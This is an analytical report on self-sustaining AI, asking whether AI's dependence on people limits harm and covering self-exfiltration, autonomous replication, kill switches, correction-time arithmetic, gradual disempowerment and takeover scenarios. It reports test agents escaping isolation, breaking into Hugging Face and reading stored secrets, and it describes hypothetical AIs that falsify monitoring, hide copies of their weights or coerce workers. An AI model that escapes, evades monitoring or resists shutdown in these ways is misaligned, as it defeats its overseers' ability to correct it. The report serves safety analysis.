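# Self-sustaining AI and the limits of human correction

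## The claim and the terms it needs

A self-sustaining AI is an AI system that can pay for, host and maintain itself without anyone choosing to support it. Nobody has built one that does all of this. Today's AI models run in data centres that companies own, on electricity from a utility, through accounts that somebody opened and somebody pays for, and any of these people can stop providing their part. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that this dependence limits the harm a system can do, because people who notice the harm can take away something the system needs. They argue that the limit disappears once the system can get those things for itself.

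Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, put the first part most plainly in the essay *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). Leike argues that owners control a model as long as they can shut it off, limit who uses it, move it to other machines or delete it. Such a model can still do damage through accident or misuse, but the owner can stop it on noticing, which limits further harm. This claim is fairly modest, because it doesn't quantify the damage done before anyone notices and holds only if somebody does notice.

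The second part has a strong and a weak version. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, gives the strong one. Grey and Segerie argue that once a system can reliably copy itself from computer to computer, shutting down servers no longer works, the copies that best evade detection crowd out the rest, and the world may pass a "point of no return" after which people cannot restore oversight. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the weak version, which is only that the risk becomes "much harder to bound".

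The difference between those versions matters because a limit that is difficult to enforce is still a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both cases by defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between "costly" and "impossible".

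This report discusses control in terms of correction, meaning any human act that stops an AI system or changes what it does, such as cutting its power, closing its accounts or retraining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched the AI literature and other safety-critical industries and found no agreed definition. It instead proposed grading cases by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt, a scheme summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Severe cases are "bounded" loss of control if they can be interrupted and "strict"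 if they resist interruption. In these terms, the claim is that dependence on people keeps even a very bad incident bounded, and that a self-sustaining system makes strict loss of control possible.

### What a model needs in order to run

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer loads the file and does a long series of calculations with those numbers for each piece of text it produces. Anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model without anyone else's permission. Meta first offered the weights of its LLaMA 1 model only to researchers who asked for them. Within a couple of weeks someone had leaked them through a file-sharing network, as the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish recounts in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). Anyone could then download them, and Meta could not recall the copies. Many developers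 now publish weights on purpose, and by Leike's test these open-weight models leave their owners' control on the day of release.

The file does nothing until it is run, which requires compute, meaning processing hardware and time on it. The amount varies widely. The strongest models run on racks of specialised chips, whereas the programmer Simon Willison, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026), used a model of 27 billion weights on a laptop. The hardware needs electricity, and it also needs a network connection if the model is to affect anything beyond its immediate surroundings.

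Most of this costs money, and most sellers want to know who is buying. A cloud company will usually ask for a means of payment and an account in a person's or a firm's name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent today as "resource-dependent", meaning that a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment, and can stop the agent by shutting down a process or revoking a password. But it also points out that whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can use it without an identity check, and that some sellers of model access and server time already accept cryptocurrency. *The Agent Economy* (2026) therefore overstates things somewhat when it says that every action current AI agents take ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

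An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. By itself, a model only turns text into more text. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, a program called scaffolding sends the model a description of a goal and the available actions. The model produces text that names an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffolding carries out that action, adds the outcome to the text and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck.

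An agent has two parts, the model and the scaffolding, which can run on different computers. The scaffolding is small and runs almost anywhere. The model often stays on its developer's servers and responds over the internet for a fee, as it did in METR's 2023 tests. An agent of this type could copy its scaffolding to a hundred machines and still depend entirely on one company, which could close its account at any time. An agent that copies an open-weight model along with its scaffolding doesn't depend on a company in this way, but it needs machines powerful enough to run the model. A report that an AI system has "copied itself" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which part was copied.

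### Three capacities, separately

"Self-sustaining" bundles together three capacities that need not arrive at the same time.

A system is self-funding if it earns at least as much money as it costs to run. Qu and colleagues count model use, tools, rented servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts among those costs. An agent could cover all of them and still be easy to stop. Suppose it sells written articles, collects the fees in its own wallet and pays for a single rented server. Even after years of profit, it would stop running if the hosting company closed its account.

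Self-hosting means obtaining computers to run on, and moving or copying to new ones, without human help. Paying for them is only one way. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, describes a prototype computer virus from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. The virus uses an AI model to break into computers, then runs the model on the graphics processors it finds there. Such a program needs no income, because the owners of the infected machines pay for the hardware and power.

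Physical self-sufficiency means keeping power, chips, buildings and robots running and replacing them as needed, without human labour. A system can have this capacity without the other two. For example, a company might automate its mines, chip factories and power stations from end to end, with AI models directing the robots, while a few managers hold the passwords that control which model runs on which machine. The machinery would keep running if everyone died, but as long as the managers are alive they can delete any model, and the models have no money of their own and no other computers to run on.

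The reverse case, in which an agent funds and hosts itself but still depends on an enormous amount of human work, is more pressing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that sustaining the current population of AI systems takes tens of millions of people. But hardly any of those people have decided to support a particular agent. A technician at a power station doesn't know what the electricity is for, and couldn't withhold it from one customer's server without cutting off everyone else's. These people therefore have much less control over the agent than a sponsor with a password has. So the threshold after which an agent needs no willing supporter is different from the threshold after which it needs no people at all. Much of the disagreement over the claim is about which of the two removes the limit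 on harm.

### Where the idea came from

The earlier threshold is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Kinniment and colleagues define it as a system's ability to do four things: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and scaffolding on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a variant that gave more weight to attack, namely exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving when no human steps in to stop the model.

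METR cared about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) because it makes an upper limit on risk hard to set. Developers can test what one copy of a model does in an afternoon. If copies multiply outside human control, developers would have to estimate what thousands or millions of them could do over years, including fairly crude things such as ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes. The argument was about future systems. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, found that they completed only the easiest of 12 tasks, and judged them far from capable of ARA.

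A model can meet the METR definition without being able to break out of its developer's servers, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a person stole or leaked the weights. Leike took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the main question about a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend is whether it can steal its own weights and copy them to a server its owner does not control, by persuading or tricking an employee or by exploiting a security flaw. The skills on METR's list matter only after that has happened, and Leike expected them to be the easier part, since far more humans could do those tasks than could break into an AI laboratory. Leike's view suits a closely guarded model, but for open-weight models the escape has in effect already happened, so METR's four abilities are the only hurdle.

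Leike was also less alarmed about the aftermath than the second half of the claim might suggest. Getting the weights back would probably be impossible, because backups are easy to make and it is hard to find them all. But the runaway model would most likely fall behind newer ones, because it would lack the chips and expertise to train a successor. It might settle into an "economic niche", quite possibly a criminal one, that covered its cloud bills. Leike thought that such a self-sustaining AI, though beyond its owner's reach, could cause a lot of harm and chaos without necessarily being catastrophic.

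The later threshold has a different origin. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, defined artificial general intelligence, a much-disputed term for AI of broadly human ability, as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly vanished and it were loaded into robot bodies, as Coinlive reported. Buterin saw this as the point at which AI stops being a tool that constantly needs people and becomes a life form able to support itself, and conceded that it would be very hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turned a similar idea into a forecasting target, which is a population of AI systems that, together with its factories and power plants, could go on making copies of itself if every human died. Cotra's version demands more than Buterin's because the robots and factories must already exist, so an AI that can run a power grid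 does not count if people still do the repairs.

This milestone is appealing because it is linked to extinction. An AI system that killed everyone while it still needed power-station staff would also destroy itself. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reached a similar conclusion from a sceptical starting point. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Vermeer wrote that the team set out to show that AI could not wipe out humanity, but ended up identifying four things it would need to do so, including the ability to keep going without human support. Extinction is a very high bar, however. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while people still did key physical jobs for them. In that case, the limit on harm would have failed well before AI stopped needing people.

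Some developers have been trying to build self-sustaining agents on purpose, so such agents could arise without an escape. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to raise money for their running costs, and create successor agents. Some of these agents have died out under market pressure. In 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports Buterin's objection that giving AI more autonomy without strong alignment to human aims increases the danger. Such an announcement is weak evidence of what the software can do, but better evidence that someone will run such a system as soon as it works.

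### What the evidence has to settle

Leike and METR both reason from what it means to control a program. Neither measured how well control works in practice, and the first half of the claim needs that kind of evidence. An off switch limits harm only if someone notices the problem, has the authority to act and acts quickly. The damage must also stop when the program does, and shutting down the program doesn't undo the theft of a document.

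Estimating how near each capacity is requires separate evidence, because progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the others. Earning money depends on markets and the price of computing, copying depends on security and identity checks, and physical upkeep depends on robots and factories. Cotra and Lee consider the same robots, but their estimates of when AI could handle physical upkeep differ by decades.

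The word "once" in the claim implies a moment when the limit disappears. Grey and Segerie's point of no return is such a moment. Qu and colleagues instead describe a spectrum of increasing independence. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs along the AI supply chain and nobody can say for certain how replaceable those people are.

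## How dependence on people limits harm

The argument that dependence limits harm has two premises: an AI system does damage only while it runs, and it runs only while people supply everything it needs. If both hold, people who notice the damage can end it by withdrawing something essential, which limits the total harm to what the system has done by then.

"Before then" could mean ten minutes or ten years, so the limit could be anything from very useful to worthless. Much depends on what people withdraw and how many of them must agree to withdraw it.

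### What people can withdraw

The table lists what a deployed AI system typically depends on. The times are rough estimates based on how these services normally work, not measurements. They run from the moment somebody decides to act.

| What the system needs | Who can withdraw it | Rough time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer, by closing an account or ending the process | Seconds to minutes |
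| A rented cloud server | The hosting company, often after a complaint or a court order | Hours to days |
| Payment accounts | A bank, card company or payment service | Hours to days, longer if the system has paid in advance |
| A network connection | The data centre or an internet provider | Minutes for one machine, far longer for a whole country |
| Electricity | The building's operator or the utility | Minutes at the building, hours or more if it has backup generators |
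| Replacement parts | Makers and sellers of chips, disks and cooling equipment | Months to years, because working hardware keeps running |

Whoever sponsors an AI system has the quickest and cheapest options for stopping it. Some companies sell tools for stopping agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one called Agent Kill Switch, made by MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It blocks the credentials an agent needs and can halt one request, one agent or an entire company account.

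Controlling an agent's money gives people less power over it than one might expect. Cutting off the money has no effect until the next bill is due. If the agent holds cryptocurrency, people can only refuse to sell it anything, because, as Qu and colleagues point out, nobody can disable its wallet through the network's own rules.

Every AI system needs electricity, but so does everybody else. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five "survival dependencies", roughly from least to most collateral damage if shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Closing one data centre has local effects, but an emergency shutdown of power and production would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. The framework therefore reserves that shutdown for cases where humans are about to lose control over their own future. It limits harm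 only if leaders are prepared to order it.

People can also limit harm more easily from a model that needs a data centre than from one that fits on a laptop. In *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib discussed OpenAI's o3, then a new model that could cost several thousand dollars per task. He reasoned that few data centres might be able to run such a model, which would make it difficult to copy elsewhere and somewhat easier to monitor and shut down, but he expected falling costs to erode this protection. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis assessed how ready various controls are. They found no technological obstacle to restricting AI at the level of the data centre, but no working prototypes for restricting it on consumer computers.

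### Harm rate and correction time

A little arithmetic makes the limit precise. The harm rate is the damage a system does per unit of time while it runs. The correction time is the time from the start of the harmful activity until people have stopped it. Total harm, H, is the harm rate added up over the correction time:

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt ≤ h_max × T

h(t) is the harm rate at time t, T is the correction time and h_max is the highest harm rate the system reaches. The inequality holds because the system can't do more harm than it would by staying at h_max for the whole period.

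Suppose an agent commits fraud that costs its victims $1 million a day. If people take five days to detect it and two more to shut it off, the correction time is seven days and the victims lose $7 million. Detecting it in one day would reduce the loss to $3 million, while detecting it in five days and shutting it off instantly would reduce the loss to $5 million. If the fraud cost $10 million a day, the loss over seven days would be $70 million, and people would have to detect it and shut it off in under 17 hours to keep the loss to $7 million.

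The harm rate can grow over time. Suppose it starts at $1 million a day and doubles daily, as it might if the agent were copying itself. After seven days the total is $127 million, of which $96 million comes from the last two days. This total is well below the upper limit of $448 million (seven days at the final rate of $64 million a day). When harm is growing, a slow shut-off allows much more of it than the rate at detection would suggest.

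Leike's claim covers only the harm that occurs after owners notice a problem. In the original fraud example, $5 million has already been lost by then, and the ability to shut the agent off limits only the remaining $2 million. A developer with an excellent off switch but poor monitoring can keep losses after that point very small and still have no idea how large the losses before it will be.

### From noticing to confirming

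Correction has five stages, in which people notice the harm, identify its source, decide to intervene, act, and confirm that the action worked. While the harm continues, a day's delay at any stage adds the same amount. A day spent arguing about the fraudulent agent adds $1 million, as does a day spent not noticing it. A delay in confirming adds harm only if the action missed something. If the shutdown overlooked a copy that did a tenth as much damage per day and ran for another 30 days, the total would rise from $7 million to $10 million.

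An incident in July 2026 shows how long these stages can take even when the developer owns everything the system runs on. During tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report (2026) gives the dates. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the compromised software offline after another alert on 5 July but resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

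The alert that finally led responders to stop the tests came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI found evidence of the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. It reported that it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

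By 27 June people had noticed the activity and knew where it came from, so noticing was not the main failure here. Stopping the test then might well have prevented the break-in two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access a month before that. According to OpenAI's public statement on the incident, Hugging Face's own security team had detected and stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies made contact. Victims can sometimes lower the harm rate in this way even when they cannot reach the AI system itself.

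OpenAI has since begun requiring responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports, so indecision now leads to a pause instead of letting the activity continue. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes takes about 20% more compute. Monitoring can also miss attacks. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, half were never caught and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios.

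When the developer isn't known, identifying the source can delay the rest of the response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which officials and analysts played senior US national security officials. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the briefing didn't name the attacker. If China was responsible, the players wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. That was incompatible with their preferred response to a rogue AI agent, which was to get China's rapid help in locking down networks. They learned the cause after a week of game time, as long as the whole correction took in the fraud example. They also rated the government's ability to shut down the affected vehicles, robots and control systems as poor. The players, some of whom had held such jobs,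 expected the response to stall, though role-play can't show how long a real one would take.

Confirming may be the hardest stage to finish, because showing that no copy of a system exists anywhere is much harder than shutting down the known copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates containing a system from removing it, and warns that lifting containment too early means starting over. In its hypothetical example, a system hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the model once people relax. After the Hugging Face incident, the essay *…but have the weights left the server?* demanded that OpenAI show that no copy was running on someone else's computer, though it conceded that such a copy doesn't seem all that likely.

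### What the limit takes for granted

The formula gives a useful number only if the harm rate has an upper limit, the harm ends when the system stops, and people can and will stop the system. The first two conditions can fail even for a system that depends entirely on people.

Even when people can switch off an AI system, they may hesitate because they rely on it, as a hospital or bank might. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore recommends investing in things like food supplies, medicines and backup power, on the grounds that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it.

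Self-sustaining operation takes away people's ability to correct an AI system. An agent that earns its own money has no sponsor who can stop paying, although its hosting company can still shut it down. If the agent also runs on many hosts and can replace the copies it loses, each company can remove only the copy it hosts. If it could maintain its own hardware and power as well, people could no longer stop it by withholding parts. At some point nobody can complete the five stages, so the correction time has no upper limit, and neither does the harm rate multiplied by the correction time. Even a low harm rate of $10,000 a day adds up to $73 million over 20 years, about ten times the damage in the fraud example.

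The total harm could still be finite. The harm rate could fall without anyone stopping the system, for example because defences improve while the runaway model becomes outdated, as Leike expected it to. If the rate started at $1 million a day and halved every 30 days, the total would never exceed about $43 million. But that limit would depend on how the system and its surroundings developed, and people could no longer lower it by responding faster.

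### Why an AI system would need a safe base

Leike's rule of thumb is that developers control a model as long as it runs on their servers. Once it runs on someone else's, the developers can only contact the people in charge there, who may be unresponsive or uncooperative. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, approached the problem from the AI system's side in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022).

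Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems of roughly human ability are coordinating to overthrow humanity, and leaves aside why they would. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by unplugging the servers, since most of them would be in a few places that people could shut down or attack once the threat became obvious. The systems would therefore need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without interference.

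The essay suggests several ways AI systems could interfere with different stages of human correction. They could falsify what a company sees on its own servers, so that they appear to be doing their jobs. They could recruit people to rent land and servers in their own names, which would make the source hard to identify. And a base with enough weapons and allies could make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries.

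Karnofsky calls these scenarios "necessarily speculative", and they depend heavily on the assumption that the systems all coordinate against humans. Still, the essay supports both halves of the argument. Even hundreds of millions of copies would be vulnerable without a safe place to run, and a base that people can't or won't shut down would make the correction time indefinite.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, Axios reports. People could then stop even a hidden AI base without finding it, by refusing to authorise its chips. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries would have to coordinate to build the mechanism into every cutting-edge AI chip.

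## Harm that switching off the AI does not end

An AI system that depends on people for everything, and so is not self-sustaining, can still do damage that switching it off would not limit.

### Damage that continues by itself

Suppose somebody uses an AI model to work out how to make a contagious virus, then releases the virus. It spreads without any computer, so switching the model off on the day of the release would not slow it. If ten people catch it at first and each infected person infects two others within five days, 10,240 people will catch it in the tenth round of infection, 50 days later. Total harm therefore includes harm that happens after the system stops, and a short correction time doesn't reduce that part.

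Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, behave similarly. A worm needs no AI model once someone has written it. Worms have already caused billions of dollars of damage, as the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

The claim about AI systems still holds, because the virus does this harm and the AI system doesn't, but defending the claim this way makes it much less reassuring. A better defence is that a virus also depends on something people can take away, namely other people close enough to infect. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures among the technologies needed for a quick response. If such measures cut new infections from two per case to 0.5, the 10,240 people in the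 tenth round would infect 5,120 others, who would infect 2,560, and about 10,240 more people would catch the virus in total.

People can also intervene before the release. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, so an AI model that supplies information removes only some of the obstacles. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which works whether or not the attacker used AI.

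How much these measures limit the harm depends on how quickly people can make and distribute masks and medicines, and the harm could still be very great. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, opposes strict controls on access to models but accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions of people, or even more.

### Damage done before anyone can react

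Speed can also make an off switch useless. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if a system's effects come fast enough, people can't turn it off in time even with full access to it. An attack that lasts ten minutes is over well before OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for pausing suspicious activity. If the attack does harm at a steady rate, cutting the correction time from 30 minutes to 11 would prevent none of the damage, while cutting it to five would prevent half.

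How much a system can do in ten minutes depends mostly on what it has access to. An agent that can make payments might empty a company's account, and one in charge of weapons could do far worse. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology, but they concede that this delay doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can skip that process.

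The obvious remedy is to limit in advance how fast the system can do harm. If a bank lets an agent transfer at most $100,000 an hour, half an hour of fraud costs no more than $50,000, however clever the agent is. Most physical damage also takes time, unless somebody has already connected the system to something that acts quickly. The system's access therefore limits even harm that happens too fast for people to react. But people have to know what access the system has. OpenAI thought its test environment isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

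### People who want to keep it running

Both of those cases assume that whoever has the off switch wants to use it. *Can't we just unplug it?* raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something. A criminal gang that runs an open-weight model for fraud won't agree. An agent that does a little damage every day for 20 years does the same total damage whether it or a gang pays for its server.

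Governments and legitimate businesses can be harder to deal with than gangs. If a state runs a harmful system in its own data centres, other states can impose sanctions, sabotage the buildings or go to war, all of which take far more resources than closing an account. An owner who makes money from a system has a reason to dispute the evidence of harm, and may have many allies. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs and people whose jobs depend on the industry, such as workers at AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers. They would have the money and political influence to defend the systems they depend on for their income.

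People may also switch a system back on after switching it off. In a post about research on emotional autonomy, Kim calls people's ability to keep a system offline after stopping it "reactivation resistance". OpenAI lacked this ability when it resumed its hacking tests in July 2026.

Still, a harmful system with human backers is probably easier to stop than a self-sustaining one of the same ability, though it may take years. Police can arrest the backers, partners can fall out, and a government can change its mind or lose power. The threat of prison can't deter copies of a program that pay for their own servers. But a system's dependence on people protects the public only if those people object to the harm and are free to act on their objection.

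### Systems that people cannot afford to switch off

Sometimes the people in charge do object, but stopping would be worse for them than carrying on. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running the US power grid, transport and communications. AI itself needs power, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, which leaves fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse the change.

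Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid makes errors costing $1 million a day. Switching it off would cause outages costing $50 million a day for the 60 days that engineers need to return to manual control, or $3 billion in total. The shutdown would take more than eight years to pay for itself, so a sensible operator might well put up with the errors. If the engineers had retired and the changeover took a year, the outages would cost about $18 billion and the shutdown would take 50 years to pay for itself, so nobody would want to use the off switch even though it still worked.

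In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden leap in AI ability or a coordinated betrayal by AI systems. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and this reason weakens as AI systems take over the work. Firms that leave decisions to AI may outcompete firms that wait for human approval, governments can give less weight to citizens whose labour they don't need, and AI-made culture can make all this seem normal. Losses in one area lead to losses in the others, since economic power brings political influence and culture shapes what people vote for and buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

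During all of this, people could keep running power stations and chip factories. If the argument is right, humanity could permanently lose control while AI systems still needed human workers, so that dependence would not necessarily keep harm limited.

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power if AI systems were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their users wanted. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Truthful AI advisers could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. This would make some people extremely powerful and others powerless, but it wouldn't disempower everyone. Davidson finds it particularly hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power to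 aligned AI. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and their AI systems could warn them and help them coordinate. Davidson guesses that humanity as a whole losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument answer that property rights are only as good as the state's enforcement of them, and that formal authority can become ceremonial, as the British monarchy's did. Davidson also constructed a version of the scenario and found it more convincing than expected. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. Competition rewards those who hand over the most to AI. People come to accept AI systems spending resources on their own aims, and most prefer AI products that play down the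 risks, while a shrinking minority still wants the truth.

Whether a company can keep people in charge and still compete depends on how long doing so slows it down. One company might tell its AI systems to make it as powerful as possible, while a rival gives the same instruction but adds that its human managers must stay in control. If that condition slows the rival down every year, the rival will eventually lose. If it causes only a single delay of a month or so while engineers check that the AI systems are aligned, the rival can compete almost as well afterwards. Nobody has good evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and the answer could differ between industries.

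Jedlička raises a different objection, that people would fight back. The scenario includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but hardly any that slows it, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička admits that the machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, so these examples are better evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed.

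Davidson also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with the help of powerful AI. This is a fair point about noticing the problem, but in the power grid example everybody knows about the errors from the start. Fixing them gets harder as the engineers leave, so the extra time helps only if people act before the engineers are gone.

Some critics question whether losing power would be bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's announcement of the paper, suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a great improvement on human government. If they are right, a society that can't switch off its AI systems may have lost control without suffering much harm.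 But it would have no way to correct the handover if they turned out to be wrong.

### AI systems that rule over the people they need

AI systems might also openly hold power over people while still needing their labour. Cotra finds this plausible, and adds that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building, perhaps in secret, the infrastructure that would eventually make the AI systems self-sufficient.

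In their conversation about self-sufficiency, Cotra and Lee discuss how such a society might operate. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI system would tell them exactly what to do, so it would need their manual labor but not their expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything humans can at a reasonable cost.

The workers could in principle end the arrangement by all stopping work together, but anyone who stopped alone would only be punished. The subjects of any dictator face the same problem. An AI system that watched through everyone's cameras would be well placed to stop people from organising.

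Lee replies that people wouldn't put up with it, and that AI systems would need tens of millions of them. Miners, loggers and telephone engineers have to work on site all over the world, which makes them hard to supervise and replace. Cotra thinks the number could be much lower if robots did most of the work. If AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough, and the AI systems would then be unaffected if everyone else refused to cooperate. The protection that people get from being needed could therefore become very weak well before AI systems can manage without people.

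AI systems that controlled weapons would be even harder to resist. In a later essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage when every country relies entirely on an automated military, and says that AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to. Cotra places this stage well after AI first becomes self-sufficient. But a government could automate its army much sooner than its mines, and AI systems would then have the means to coerce the workers they still needed.

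### Extinction and the AI's own survival

Even extinction, the one harm that seems to require a self-sufficient AI system, could happen earlier. AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would, in Cotra's words, be "taking themselves down with us", which gives them a reason to wait but doesn't prevent them from acting early. A virus would be just as deadly if the power stations failed a few weeks after their staff died. Cotra's premise implies that extinction has to wait for self-sufficiency only if we also assume that the AI system, or the person using it, cares whether the system survives.

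This is a reasonable assumption for the systems Cotra has in mind. Their own aims conflict with humanity's, and a system can achieve almost any long-term aim more easily if it is still running. A competent system of this kind would avoid destroying its own power supply.

An AI system that still depends on people could nevertheless cause a catastrophe, or help someone else cause one. Somebody who wants to kill as many people as possible may not mind losing the AI model that helped. An AI system might care only about finishing its current task, and not about what happens afterwards. It might also start a catastrophe by mistake, or overestimate how well its robots would manage without people. Overestimating them would be fairly easy in the ambiguous period that Cotra expects before full self-sufficiency.

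The argument also applies only to the death of the last person. An AI system with the goal of surviving could kill most of humanity and keep the workers it needed.

Killing everyone would be extremely difficult for a dependent system, even if it didn't care about surviving. It would have to reach people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations, and it might lose power before it finished. Such an attack seems much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, so it matters what the survivors could do next.

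### Severity and recovery

The severity of a harm does not determine whether people can recover from it. A pandemic that killed 30% of humanity would kill about 2.5 billion people, but the survivors could govern themselves and rebuild. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its old size in about 36 years. A permanent takeover by AI might kill nobody and still leave every later generation without a say in its own future.

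An AI's ability to sustain itself probably affects recovery from a catastrophe more than the catastrophe's severity. If the AI system that caused the catastrophe depends on people, the survivors can leave the machines off, and in a bad enough catastrophe the machines will stop anyway for lack of power and repairs. A self-sustaining AI would keep running and could obstruct rebuilding. Extinction is an exception because it leaves nobody to rebuild. Gradual disempowerment and rule by AI systems that need workers are also exceptions, because people keep the machines running but can't regain control.

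In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for making recovery much easier. They expect very capable AI models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and think it must become central. Kapoor and Narayanan, who define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, had already proposed it as one of the main defences in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

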